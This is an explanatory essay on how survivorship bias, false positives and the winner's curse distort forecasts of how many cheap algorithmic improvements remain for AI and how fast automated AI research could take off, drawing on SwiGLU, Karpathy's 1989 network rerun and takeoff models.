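# Survivorship bias in estimates of how many cheap algorithmic improvements AI has left

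## Algorithmic improvements, overhang and takeoff

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more compute (the arithmetic operations that go into training), and researchers find ways to get more out of the same compute. An algorithmic improvement is a change to a model's architecture, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), data handling or training recipe that gives the same performance for less compute, or more performance for the same compute.

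Some of the best-known improvements fit into a few lines of code. Some forecasters infer from this that many equally simple ones are still unfound, and that AI systems doing research could find them quickly. The histories behind that inference mostly list ideas that worked and leave out most of those that researchers tried and dropped. This introduces survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only the cases that succeeded. It is unclear how much this distorts the forecast.

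### A small change to the transformer

The transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. Part of it is a feed-forward layer, which multiplies its input by a table of learned numbers, applies a simple function called the activation function, and multiplies the result by a second table. A common early choice of activation function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

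In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) replaced that step with a gate. The gated layer makes two separate products from the same input, passes one through an activation function, and multiplies the two number by number. This takes three tables instead of two, so Shazeer cut the layer's inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the model's size and computation unchanged. Shazeer trained each version to fill in missing stretches of text. At the end of the full run, the ReLU model had a log-perplexity of 1.677 on unseen text (lower is better), and a gated variant called SwiGLU had 1.636. The gap of 0.041 is several times the typical difference between repeat runs of one design.

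SwiGLU is now a default, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) include it in the "modern" transformer they use as a reference in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Nobody derived it from theory. Shazeer did not explain why it works and credited "divine benevolence", and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

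SwiGLU is a good example of a cheap win, meaning an algorithmic improvement that is simple to state and implement and needs little compute to find. A full pretraining run took roughly 22 hours at the speed Shazeer reports, about 0.15 seconds per training step on a small cluster of Google's chips. Such wins are common among the ideas that lasted. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But all 36 are successes, and the compute needed to find a cheap win should include the experiments that failed along the way. If fifty failures came before it, finding the win took more compute than the successful experiment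 alone would suggest.

### Measuring an improvement in compute

Researchers compare improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates this gain by looking for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement outperforms a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives the gain, or at least a lower bound on it.

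Suppose the old method needs 600 units of compute to reach some level of performance. A 2× improvement reduces that to 300, and a further 1.5× improvement reduces it to 200, for a total gain of 3×. The gains multiply this way only if the two changes are independent, meaning the second saves a third of the compute with or without the first. If both help by steadying the early part of training, the second may add little to the first. Its gain might then be 1.1×, making the total 2.2×.

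Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and reverted four of its components, including SwiGLU, to older versions. When they measured the components one at a time, the gains multiplied to 3.55×, including 1.17× for SwiGLU over GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. When they reverted all four together, the measured gain was only 1.33× based on fitted trend lines, or 2.7× based on individual training runs. They guess that swapping a single part exaggerates what it contributed, just as a Model T engine may run worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in the Model T.

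The gain from an algorithmic improvement can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. The design might give a 1.1× gain in a run of 10^20 operations and a 4× gain in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size could easily have discarded it.

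### Two worlds with the same history

The word "overhang" has been used inconsistently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone has written the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. A commenter on the forum post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* complained that people use "X overhang" for two opposite situations, and the poster agreed that "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms" was the clearer description. For forecasts of fast progress, the relevant meaning of "algorithmic overhang" is a stock of undiscovered improvements that existing hardware could exploit and that researchers could therefore collect quickly.

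In two hypothetical worlds, researchers have found the same 200 cheap improvements over the same ten years, each worth 1.03×, so their records of past discoveries are identical. The rich world has another 200 such improvements left to find, and the depleted world has four. If all the gains are independent, which is a generous assumption, the remaining improvements multiply to about 370× in the rich world and about 1.13× in the depleted one.

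Suppose AI systems take over the research in both worlds and try ideas ten times as fast on the same chips. Human researchers had been finding about twenty cheap improvements a year. In the rich world, the AI systems start at about two hundred a year and use up most of the stock within a couple of years, even though the last few are harder to find. Humans would have needed well over a decade. Nobody has to build a new chip factory first, so the gains arrive in a jump, as soon as developers train new models with the improvements.

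In the depleted world, the same systems find the four remaining cheap improvements early, and their later experiments fail. Large improvements may well exist there too, perhaps a new architecture, but by assumption they are not cheap. If finding them takes big training runs, ten times as many researchers will spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

The obvious objection to thinking we live in the rich world is that people would already have found the remaining cheap improvements. A post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter tentatively raises this objection to the idea that automated researchers could find many improvements that work without extra training compute. It also gives the standard answer, that a data centre full of geniuses might succeed where people have not. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard people have looked. The absence of further wins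 is decent evidence that few remain if researchers have tested tens of thousands of simple ideas, but weak evidence if they have tested a few hundred. Counting the successes can't settle this, because the number is the same in both worlds.

Treating the stock of improvements as fixed is a simplification. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* contrasts this with a picture in which growing compute keeps adding improvements that were useless or invisible in smaller training runs. On that view, the stock can run low at one scale and refill at the next. But the case that matters here is one in which the supply of chips stays fixed, so the stock would not refill.

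### When the research feeds back on itself

So far the automated researchers have worked at a constant pace. But better software also produces more or better automated researchers, which could lead to a software-driven takeoff, in which AI progresses rapidly because AI systems improve AI software, while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the mechanism with a toy model.

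Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of progress doubles the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

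Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers instead of six. The two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, every doubling takes less time than the last. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and this is the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down.

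Forecasters summarise this with the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. The feedback loop accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Epoch AI notes that published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

People often confuse an overhang with a high r. The overhang is a stock of improvements, while r describes how quickly they get harder to find. If r were 0.5, there would be no runaway loop, but ten times the cumulative research effort would still make software about three times as efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research separately from the acceleration or deceleration that follows, which depends on r. It also includes a ceiling on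 how good software can get, with r falling as software approaches it. Roughly speaking, r can stay high for longer in the rich world, because the next improvement is not much harder to find than the last one, while in the depleted world r is already low for cheap improvements.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That speed does not settle whether r is above 1. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders are unlikely to find much public record of what leading labs have tried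 and what failed.

### Hits, misses and the denominator

The hit rate is the share of all ideas researchers tried that pass a stated test of success. The denominator includes ideas that failed and ideas that nobody reported. A hit rate means nothing without a clear test and a defined set of ideas.

Shazeer's experiment compared seven alternatives with ReLU, and the number that beat it depended on the test. In short training runs, all seven had better average scores than ReLU, a hit rate of 100%. In the full run, which was eight times as long, only five did. After further training on language tasks, six had a better average score than ReLU on the SuperGLUE benchmark. Five had better exact-match accuracy on SQuAD, a question-answering test, but they were not the same five as in the full run. Some of these differences are smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a test that required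 a clear margin would give even lower hit rates.

Which ideas are counted matters at least as much. Shazeer reported seven alternatives, and the paper gives no count of any others that were tried and dropped. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) also includes ELU, SELU, sigmoid and softplus as candidate replacements for ReLU. Adding those to the denominator could change the hit rate for "new activation functions" a good deal, even though SwiGLU would be just as good.

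The two worlds have identical lists of two hundred successes, but researchers may have tried 1,000 ideas to get them in the rich world and 10,000 in the depleted one, where nearly all of the recent attempts failed. In that case, a full record of attempts, including the uncounted failures, would make the worlds easy to tell apart. But the hit rate could also be low in a rich world if researchers lacked research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run before seeing their results, and so wasted most of their attempts while plenty of good ideas remained untried. A low hit rate alone is therefore not enough to determine which world we are in.

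## The argument that late, simple discoveries imply many more

The inference from past discoveries to a large remaining stock of cheap wins rests on four premises:

1. Simple, valuable tricks went unfound or unused for years.
2. They would have worked earlier, on the computers and data of the time.
3. They are typical of what researchers have still not found.
4. A faster searcher would find the rest quickly.

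If all four premises hold, many cheap improvements remain, and automated researchers would find most of them soon after starting work. The historical record supports the first premise well, and the second for some tricks but not others. The last two are each plausible, but the most natural way to defend the claim about speed undermines the claim that the old cases are typical.

### Four tricks that came late

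A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies them by numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. Each adjustment depends on the gradient, which the training program calculates layer by layer, from the last back to the first. In a network with many layers, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the early layers, which then barely learn. Scaled initialisation, ReLU and residual connections all help with this. Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

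| Trick | What it does | First proposal | First convincing demonstration | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled initialisation | Makes starting weights smaller where a unit has more inputs | Late 1980s | 2010 | Mid-2010s |
| ReLU | Turns negative numbers into zero | 1969 | 2009–2011 | From 2012 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | 1990s, in a related form | 2015 | From 2016 |
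| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | 2012 | 2012 | Within about two years |

Suppose a network's starting weights are so small that each layer halves the signal. With one layer that hardly matters, but after twenty layers the signal is about a million times weaker. Scaled initialisation prevents this by dividing the random starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs, which keeps the signal roughly the same size throughout. *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization* (Thimm and Fiesler, 1994) reviewed work on starting weights by thirteen research groups, at least three of which already used that square root. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) included a version among its practical tricks. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed how much badly scaled weights were holding back deep networks.

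Some of the best-known networks still did not scale their initial weights to suit each layer. AlexNet, the image classifier whose victory in a 2012 contest made deep learning popular, gave its initial weights the same small spread in every layer. Chintala (2014) reported in a forum post that scaling them let AlexNet reach the same error in 50 passes through the training images instead of 90. If every pass takes the same compute, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8× from a very small change to the code. A commenter then noticed that Chintala's code left out a factor of √3 and so did not match the 1998 scaling formula. Chintala called this "a good bug" that people had left in because it worked slightly better.

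ReLU took longer to be widely adopted. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969 in a model of vision, but most researchers preferred smooth S-shaped curves such as the sigmoid. These curves flatten at both ends, where the gradient is close to zero and learning stalls. Between 2009 and 2011, three groups, which included LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio respectively, found that ReLU tended to work better, and AlexNet used it in 2012.

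For residual connections, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) traces their roots to June 1991, when his student Sepp Hochreiter analysed why gradients vanish. In 1997 they introduced the LSTM, a network for sequences that carries a signal from one step to the next multiplied by exactly 1, so that it does not fade. Schmidhuber's group applied the principle to networks with hundreds of layers in May 2015, and a simpler version, ResNet, won the main image-recognition contest that December. The delay is 24 years if counted from 1991, but only seven months if counted from the first very deep networks. Schmidhuber has an obvious stake in the earlier date, but the LSTM does contain the central idea.

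Hinton and colleagues described dropout in 2012 and AlexNet used it the same year, so any delay came before anyone proposed it.

*"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the stories of scaled weights and ReLU. It adds a third trick, taking larger steps when small gradients keep pointing the same way, which it dates to 2012. Yudkowsky and Soares use these stories to argue that simple insights can take decades, so nobody should count on developers finding the ones needed for safe AI in time. They do not estimate how many simple insights remain. They also say that scaled weights arrived six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943. That cannot be right if Thimm and Fiesler were reviewing scaled weights in 1994, and the long delay was mostly in using the trick.

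### Going back to 1989

Establishing whether the tricks would have worked earlier is harder, but in 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran an experiment that came close to testing this. He re-created a network that LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then improved it using what the field had learned over the next 33 years.

The network had about 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from a later collection. The copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

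Karpathy then switched to a modern loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors), which let the network fit its training images perfectly but left 87 mistakes on the test. A modern optimiser reduced that to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network saw more variety, reduced it to 43. Adding dropout, and switching to ReLU to go with it, left 32 mistakes, about 60% fewer than at the start. All of this would have run on the 1989 workstation, although training would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three.

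This is a large improvement in accuracy, but it is hard to convert into a compute-equivalent gain. The improved recipe used almost four times as much compute, and the old recipe might never have got down to 32 mistakes on those images, however long it trained. Karpathy found that extra passes alone improved the old recipe little.

After that, Karpathy began to run out of easy ideas. Weight normalisation, a later method for stabilising training, gave no substantial gain, and a miniature transformer for images could not match the 1989 design. More data did help. With 50,000 training images, the old recipe made 54 mistakes and the modern one made 24. He expected any further large gains to require a bigger network, and therefore more computing power.

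Somebody in 1989 with the right list of ideas could have more than halved the error rate, but nobody had that list. Karpathy chose from ideas that had survived decades of testing, yet only three of the seven changes he names clearly reduced the test errors: the optimiser, the shifted images and dropout. A researcher in 1989 with one workstation could have run about thirty twelve-day experiments a year, and most of them would have had to test ideas that are now forgotten.

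ReLU is one of the changes that did little, since Karpathy saw no substantial gain when he swapped it into the original network on its own. This suggests an objection to the second premise. Researchers may have ignored some tricks because the tricks did nothing for the networks they had the computing power to train. Thimm and Fiesler's experiments support this objection. They tested networks with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) on eight data sets, and found that starting weights somewhat smaller than the ideal did little harm. One fixed spread of weights came close enough to the best result that they suggested it as a simple method, which was reasonable for networks with one hidden layer but bad advice for a network with twenty.

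Residual connections are an even clearer case, because nobody in 1991 could have trained a hundred-layer network on a large collection of photographs. In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* (2012), Hinton attributed the earlier disappointments to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen starting weights. Of these three problems, only the choice of starting weights had a simple fix.

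If a trick only started to work once computers were bigger, its late arrival is not evidence that researchers overlooked it. But bigger computers do not explain the AlexNet case, because scaled weights helped that network immediately on existing hardware, and the formula for scaling them was sixteen years old.

The objection can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen argues that good ideas often fail until their "ripe time", and that old failures are worth retrying once the surrounding technology has improved. His examples are mostly companies and consumer products, but the argument also applies to AI research. Available compute has grown enormously, and researchers have probably not retested every idea that failed on a small network in 1995 or 2015. Some of those ideas might be cheap improvements today.

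### Whether the remembered tricks are typical

Even if researchers did overlook all four tricks, the histories of those tricks do not show that many more like them remain. Those histories are subject to survivorship bias because hardly anyone writes about the simple ideas from 1990 that still do not work, although there must be far more of them than ideas that turned out to work.

Thimm and Fiesler's review describes some of the ideas that were later dropped. Alongside the square-root rules, it covers a method that calculates some of the starting weights by inverting a matrix, and another that starts from typical examples found by grouping the data. Some of the proposals had no experiments behind them, and others had been tried only on speech. In 1994, the family of ideas that won was one of a dozen or so suggestions and not obviously the best. Popular retellings keep only that family, so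 their readers will naturally think the answer was easy to see.

The LessWrong post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* openly reasons from hand-picked successes. The author once made a biochemical simulation about a hundred times faster by rewriting it in C and tweaking it. In a translation program, changing the order of three loops cut the work from about 90 trillion operations to about 10 million. The author concludes from such cases that there is "lots of fruit to be picked", but warns readers not to put much confidence in this view. The cases are useful evidence about ordinary software, where a programmer can count the operations beforehand and know that a change will help, but the effects of training tricks such as SwiGLU are harder to predict.

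The old cases may also be atypical because of when they happened. From the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, few researchers worked on neural networks, and reviewers sometimes rejected papers just for being about them, so a good idea could easily go unused for a decade. Far more people now work on language models, with far better tools, so ideas of the same quality probably go unnoticed less often.

None of this shows that few cheap wins remain. It removes a reason for thinking that there are many, which leaves the question open.

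### What a long delay implies about the search

The fourth premise has a different problem, because a long delay can mean either that nobody was looking or that people looked hard and the trick was difficult to find.

How long researchers took to find a trick is not enough to predict how quickly an automated laboratory would find it. If a trick took twenty years to find, researchers may have tried ten relevant ideas a year when one in 200 was good, or 1,000 a year when one in 20,000 was good. The expected wait is twenty years either way. A laboratory that can test 5,000 ideas a year should find the trick in about two weeks in the first case and about four years in the second.

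There is some evidence that important advances are hard to identify beforehand. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until one did. Few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to succeed, and doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by ten years. Korzekwa admits that his sample is biased, and these are much larger inventions than a new activation function. But if researchers with years of experience cannot tell which ideas are promising, a faster searcher will also have to run many failed experiments, unless it has much better research taste.

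Someone defending quick collection can reply that the old delays came from neglect, and that perhaps a diligent searcher would have found the tricks in weeks. This is a fair reply, and probably true of the lean years. But if neglect explains the delays, the old cases are a poor guide to a field that is no longer neglected, which weakens the third premise. The old cases may be typical if researchers were looking hard all along, but then the search is slow even when people are diligent.

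AlexNet is the best evidence that there is a middle ground. For two years it was among the most closely studied networks in the world, and people still copied its starting weights without checking them. Researchers in popular fields may neglect default settings as long as the results are good enough. A patient automated researcher could well find more gains about as large as the 1.8× gain in this case, but one example is far from enough to show that there are hundreds.

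AI systems might also be good at the searches that humans find hardest, so an idea that took humans a long time to find might not take an AI as long. But testing whether a training trick works requires training models with it, which takes time on the same scarce chips.

### Near the ceiling, or thousands of person-years below it

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an older debate about how much room for improvement an approach usually has. He loosely associates one side with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. On this view, once people seriously try to do something in machine learning, they soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Byrnes makes an exception for paradigm changes, where people switch to doing something different rather than doing the same thing more efficiently.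 Christiano's own version was stronger. In 2018 he wrote that twenty good graduate students from 1990, with a big budget and the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years, or sixty person-years of work.

The opposing view is that any approach leaves a long tail of improvements to discover. Together, these improvements make the approach orders of magnitude more efficient, but finding them takes many thousands of person-years.

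If Christiano is right, most of the famous late tricks only became useful once hardware improved, and not much is left to find at today's scale. The long-tail view, that many simple improvements remain undiscovered, gives more support to the expectation that automated researchers will make quick gains. A hundred thousand AI researchers working at human speed would put in ten thousand person-years of thinking in about five weeks. But a fixed supply of chips would not let them run a matching number of experiments in that time, so their progress would depend heavily on how many of the remaining improvements can be found by thought alone.

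Karpathy's exercise is a small-scale version of Christiano's thought experiment. The easy gains came quickly and then ran out, which seems to support Christiano. But unlike Christiano's hypothetical students, Karpathy already knew which ideas had worked.

Byrnes mostly agrees with Christiano. He thinks the history of language models fits Christiano's view, partly because he counts fewer large gains than most people do. He also suspects that one famous correction, in 2022, came late because it mattered little until training runs were huge. He qualifies this reading with a big "if", and says that he is not an expert and that such analogies are not strong evidence.

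In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts a sudden takeoff, although he thinks current methods are already near their ceiling. He does not believe that language models will ever lead to superintelligence, and he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see them as on a smooth path towards it. He expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm that resembles the learning algorithm of the human brain. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and he argues that it must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome.

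The view that people quickly get close to the ceiling then supports a fast transition, because once the new paradigm does anything impressive, researchers would need little further work to get most of what it can offer. Byrnes guesses that reaching superintelligence from that point would take between zero and thirty person-years, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions. He also expects the new systems to learn without large collections of human text and to need about a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022, so each experiment would be quick and cheap. He estimates that the whole transition would take two years or less, even if AI systems do none of the research.

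A shortage of easy improvements to today's language models would not count against Byrnes's forecast, which depends on a single large discovery that people have been missing for decades. He concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a new paradigm would probably become useful first on a massive cluster, while its algorithms were still inefficient. In the commenter's view, somebody would use far more hardware to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The transition would then start earlier and take longer. In the post, Byrnes answers a similar argument by saying that a gradual transition needs a bottleneck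 that is slow to remove but still lets early versions do impressive work, and he cannot think of one. The commenter's argument suggests an obvious candidate, compute, which researchers would need in large amounts until they had made the algorithms efficient.

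## What goes wrong when only successes are counted

Survivorship bias in histories of AI research combines three errors. Someone who sees only the successes will overestimate how often ideas work and how much the successful ones helped, and underestimate the resources it took to find each one.

These are worth separating because they affect different parts of the forecast. For example, adding the failures back can make the estimated cost of AI progress many times higher without changing a direct measurement of how fast AI has progressed.

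### How many apparent successes are real

Leaving out failures inflates the hit rate by shrinking the denominator. Less obviously, some of the reported successes are changes that don't help and only tested well by chance.

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 changes to a training recipe, and 5% of them, or 50, help. Each idea gets one test, which useful ideas pass 80% of the time (the test's power) and useless ideas pass 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). On average, 40 of the 50 useful ideas and 47.5 of the 950 useless ones pass, so only 46% of the 87.5 apparent successes are real. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this kind of calculation famous by arguing that, in most research settings, a published claim is more likely to be false than true.

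The answer depends heavily on how many of the ideas were any good to begin with. With the same test and 1,000 ideas each time:

| Ideas that truly help | Real successes | False successes | Share of successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| None | 0 | 50 | 0% |

If a field slowly ran out of good ideas, its apparent successes would fall from 200 per 1,000 ideas to 50 and then stay there. A steady supply of papers announcing improvements is therefore weak evidence that many improvements remain.

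The share of useful ideas may well fall as a technology matures. Colson, Sibley and Spiegel argue in *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* that this happens to companies. A school coach's advice would probably help a beginner at basketball but make a star player worse. Kohavi (2022), in slides on online experiments, shows that about 6% of a company's apparent wins are false if a third of its ideas work, rising to 22% if a tenth work. These figures are consistent with 80% power and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, half the rate in the table, so they are somewhat optimistic.

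Many machine-learning papers do not meet even the 5% standard. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, but no more than 13% backed this up with a significance test. Among papers that classify images, the typical lead was one percentage point on a test set of 500 images, or five images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that the chance of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers, and above 30% in 58% of them. Language-model researchers usually test on far more data, so luck in the test set affects their results less, but their results still vary by chance between training runs.

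The problem gets worse when teams can choose which results to report. Suppose each team tests five versions of its idea and reports only the best. If the five tests are independent, the chance that a useless idea passes at least once rises to 23%, so about 215 of the 950 useless ideas look like successes. Even if all 50 useful ideas pass, they make up no more than 19% of the apparent successes.

A second test removes most of the false successes. If the 87.5 ideas that passed go through another independent test of the same quality, 32 of the useful ones pass again, along with about 2.4 of the useless ones. This raises the share of useful ideas among those that pass to 93%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, make the same argument for replication in general. However, 18 of the original 50 useful ideas have now been rejected.

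The second test needs to be independent, because repeating an unfair comparison gives the same unfair answer. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a case from 2018, when Gábor Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements in language modelling. The original researchers had credited new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. With equally careful tuning, the LSTM, hardly changed since 1997, performed best. If ten of the 47.5 false successes came from a flaw like this, and the second test repeated the flaw, the share of successes that were real would reach only about 73%. Controlled retests by other teams are a better check than a second run by the same team.

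The 46% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for AI research, because it assumes that 5% of ideas are useful and nobody knows the real share. The calculation also treats all ideas that pass the test alike, whether they pass narrowly or easily, although an idea that beats the old method by ten times the noise is almost certainly a real improvement. In their reply to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) accept that false claims are common but call his argument partly circular, because his model treats even the best studies as no more than modest evidence.

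*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses another objection, that ideas are not simply true or false. Almost any change to a training recipe has some effect, even if it is only a gain of 1.0001×, so the share of "real" successes depends on the threshold chosen. For a forecast, the size of the gains is often more useful than that share.

### How much the successes gain

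When researchers select results because they look good, those results tend to overstate the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It affects real improvements as well as useless ones. The ideas that look best are usually good ideas that were also helped by chance, and that help does not carry over to the next training run.

Suppose a comparison between two training recipes measures the gain with a typical error of about 5%. If the test has a 5% false-positive rate, an idea needs a measured gain of about 1.09× to pass. An idea with a true gain of 1.03× has only about a 15% chance of passing. When it does, the researchers will report a gain of at least 1.09×, an improvement roughly three times the true one. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove that, in general, the lower a test's power, the larger the relative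 overstatement among results that pass.

The standard correction is to shrink each measured gain towards the average for all the ideas tried. The amount of shrinkage is easiest to calculate using the logarithms of the gains, because gains multiply and so their logarithms add. An idea that changes nothing has a gain of 1×, which has a logarithm of zero.

Let the measured effect be the true effect plus noise. Across all the ideas that researchers try, suppose the true effects have an average of zero and a variance of τ², and the noise has an average of zero and a variance of σ². If the noise is unrelated to the true effects, the variances add, so the measured effects have a variance of τ² + σ². Only τ² of that comes from real differences between ideas. The best straight-line prediction of the true effect multiplies the measured effect by their covariance divided by the variance of the measurements.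 The covariance is also τ², because the noise contributes nothing to it. The shrinkage factor is therefore

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If both distributions are bell-shaped, this gives the exact expected value of the true effect.

When τ equals σ, the factor is one half. A measured gain of 1.10× has a logarithm of 0.095, and half of that is 0.048, which converts back to an expected true gain of about 1.05×. If τ is three times σ, the factor is 0.9 and the expected gain is 1.09×. If τ is half of σ, the factor is 0.2 and the expected gain is 1.02×. SwiGLU probably needs little correction, since its lead over ReLU was several times the typical difference between repeat runs.

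Assuming that the average idea does nothing may be too optimistic. If the average idea does harm, the correction pulls measured gains towards a value below 1×. With τ equal to σ and an average effect of about 0.95×, a measured 1.10× would have an expected true value of 1.02×.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in a simple form of automated research. They had small Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 separate questions.

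The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instructions were only one sentence long. After that, between 4% and 39% of rewrites improved the instructions, depending on the set-up, and the average rewrite made them worse. The final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the program used 16 questions to choose between versions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. A version of the shrinkage formula above predicted what fraction of the winning rewrite's lead over the others in its round was real, with an average error of about 0.06.

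Rewriting instructions takes far fewer resources than changing how a model trains, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment shows that automating a search does not remove the winner's curse. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and none reliably did better over a whole run than keeping whichever rewrite scored best.

Trying more ideas makes the problem worse if the tests stay equally noisy. On average, the best of four equally good candidates will look better than it is by about 1.03 times the typical error, and the best of sixteen by about 1.77. With a typical error of 5%, a researcher who tests sixteen useless ideas and reports only the best one will find a gain of about 1.09× on average. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines this effect in a comparison of programs that choose machine-learning models automatically and report their best score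 on the test data. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between one program and its best competitor was smaller than an upper estimate of what this selection alone could produce.

Shrinkage works well if the researcher knows how widely the true effects vary. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments. Among those that passed a significance test, the corrected estimates were right on average, but the correction used the true distribution of effects. For training recipes, nobody outside the labs has that distribution, and a list of successes is not enough to estimate it, so the missing failures that cause the overstatement also make it hard to correct.

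Multiplying published gains together compounds their errors. Ten independent gains of 1.10× appear to make training 2.6 times as efficient. If each is really 1.05×, the total is 1.6×.

### What each success cost

Suppose researchers have found ten independent improvements, and each really does make training 1.2 times as efficient. Together they make training about 6.2 times as efficient, whether the researchers tried 20 ideas or 500, because ideas that nobody adopted don't change efficiency.

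The group that made 20 attempts ran two experiments per success, while the group that made 500 ran fifty. If every experiment costs the same, the second group spent 25 times as much for the same progress.

Comparing how much compute an old and a new training recipe need for the same performance measures efficiency directly. This measurement already accounts for failures, so adding them back raises the estimate of the effort behind past progress without lowering the estimate of the progress itself. It also accounts for useless changes that developers adopted by mistake, since they add nothing to the measured total.

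*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives an example of an overall measurement by publishing the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the company trains it for particular tasks. OpenAI had published its own trend a month earlier. The number of experiments that failed along the way doesn't affect the measurement of a model's loss. But loss also falls when developers use more compute, so turning this trend into one for efficiency would require knowing each model's training compute.

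An estimate built from individual papers has no such protection, because it includes any false successes and inflated gains they report. So it matters a great deal whether a forecaster's figure for past progress comes from measuring whole training recipes or from multiplying published improvements.

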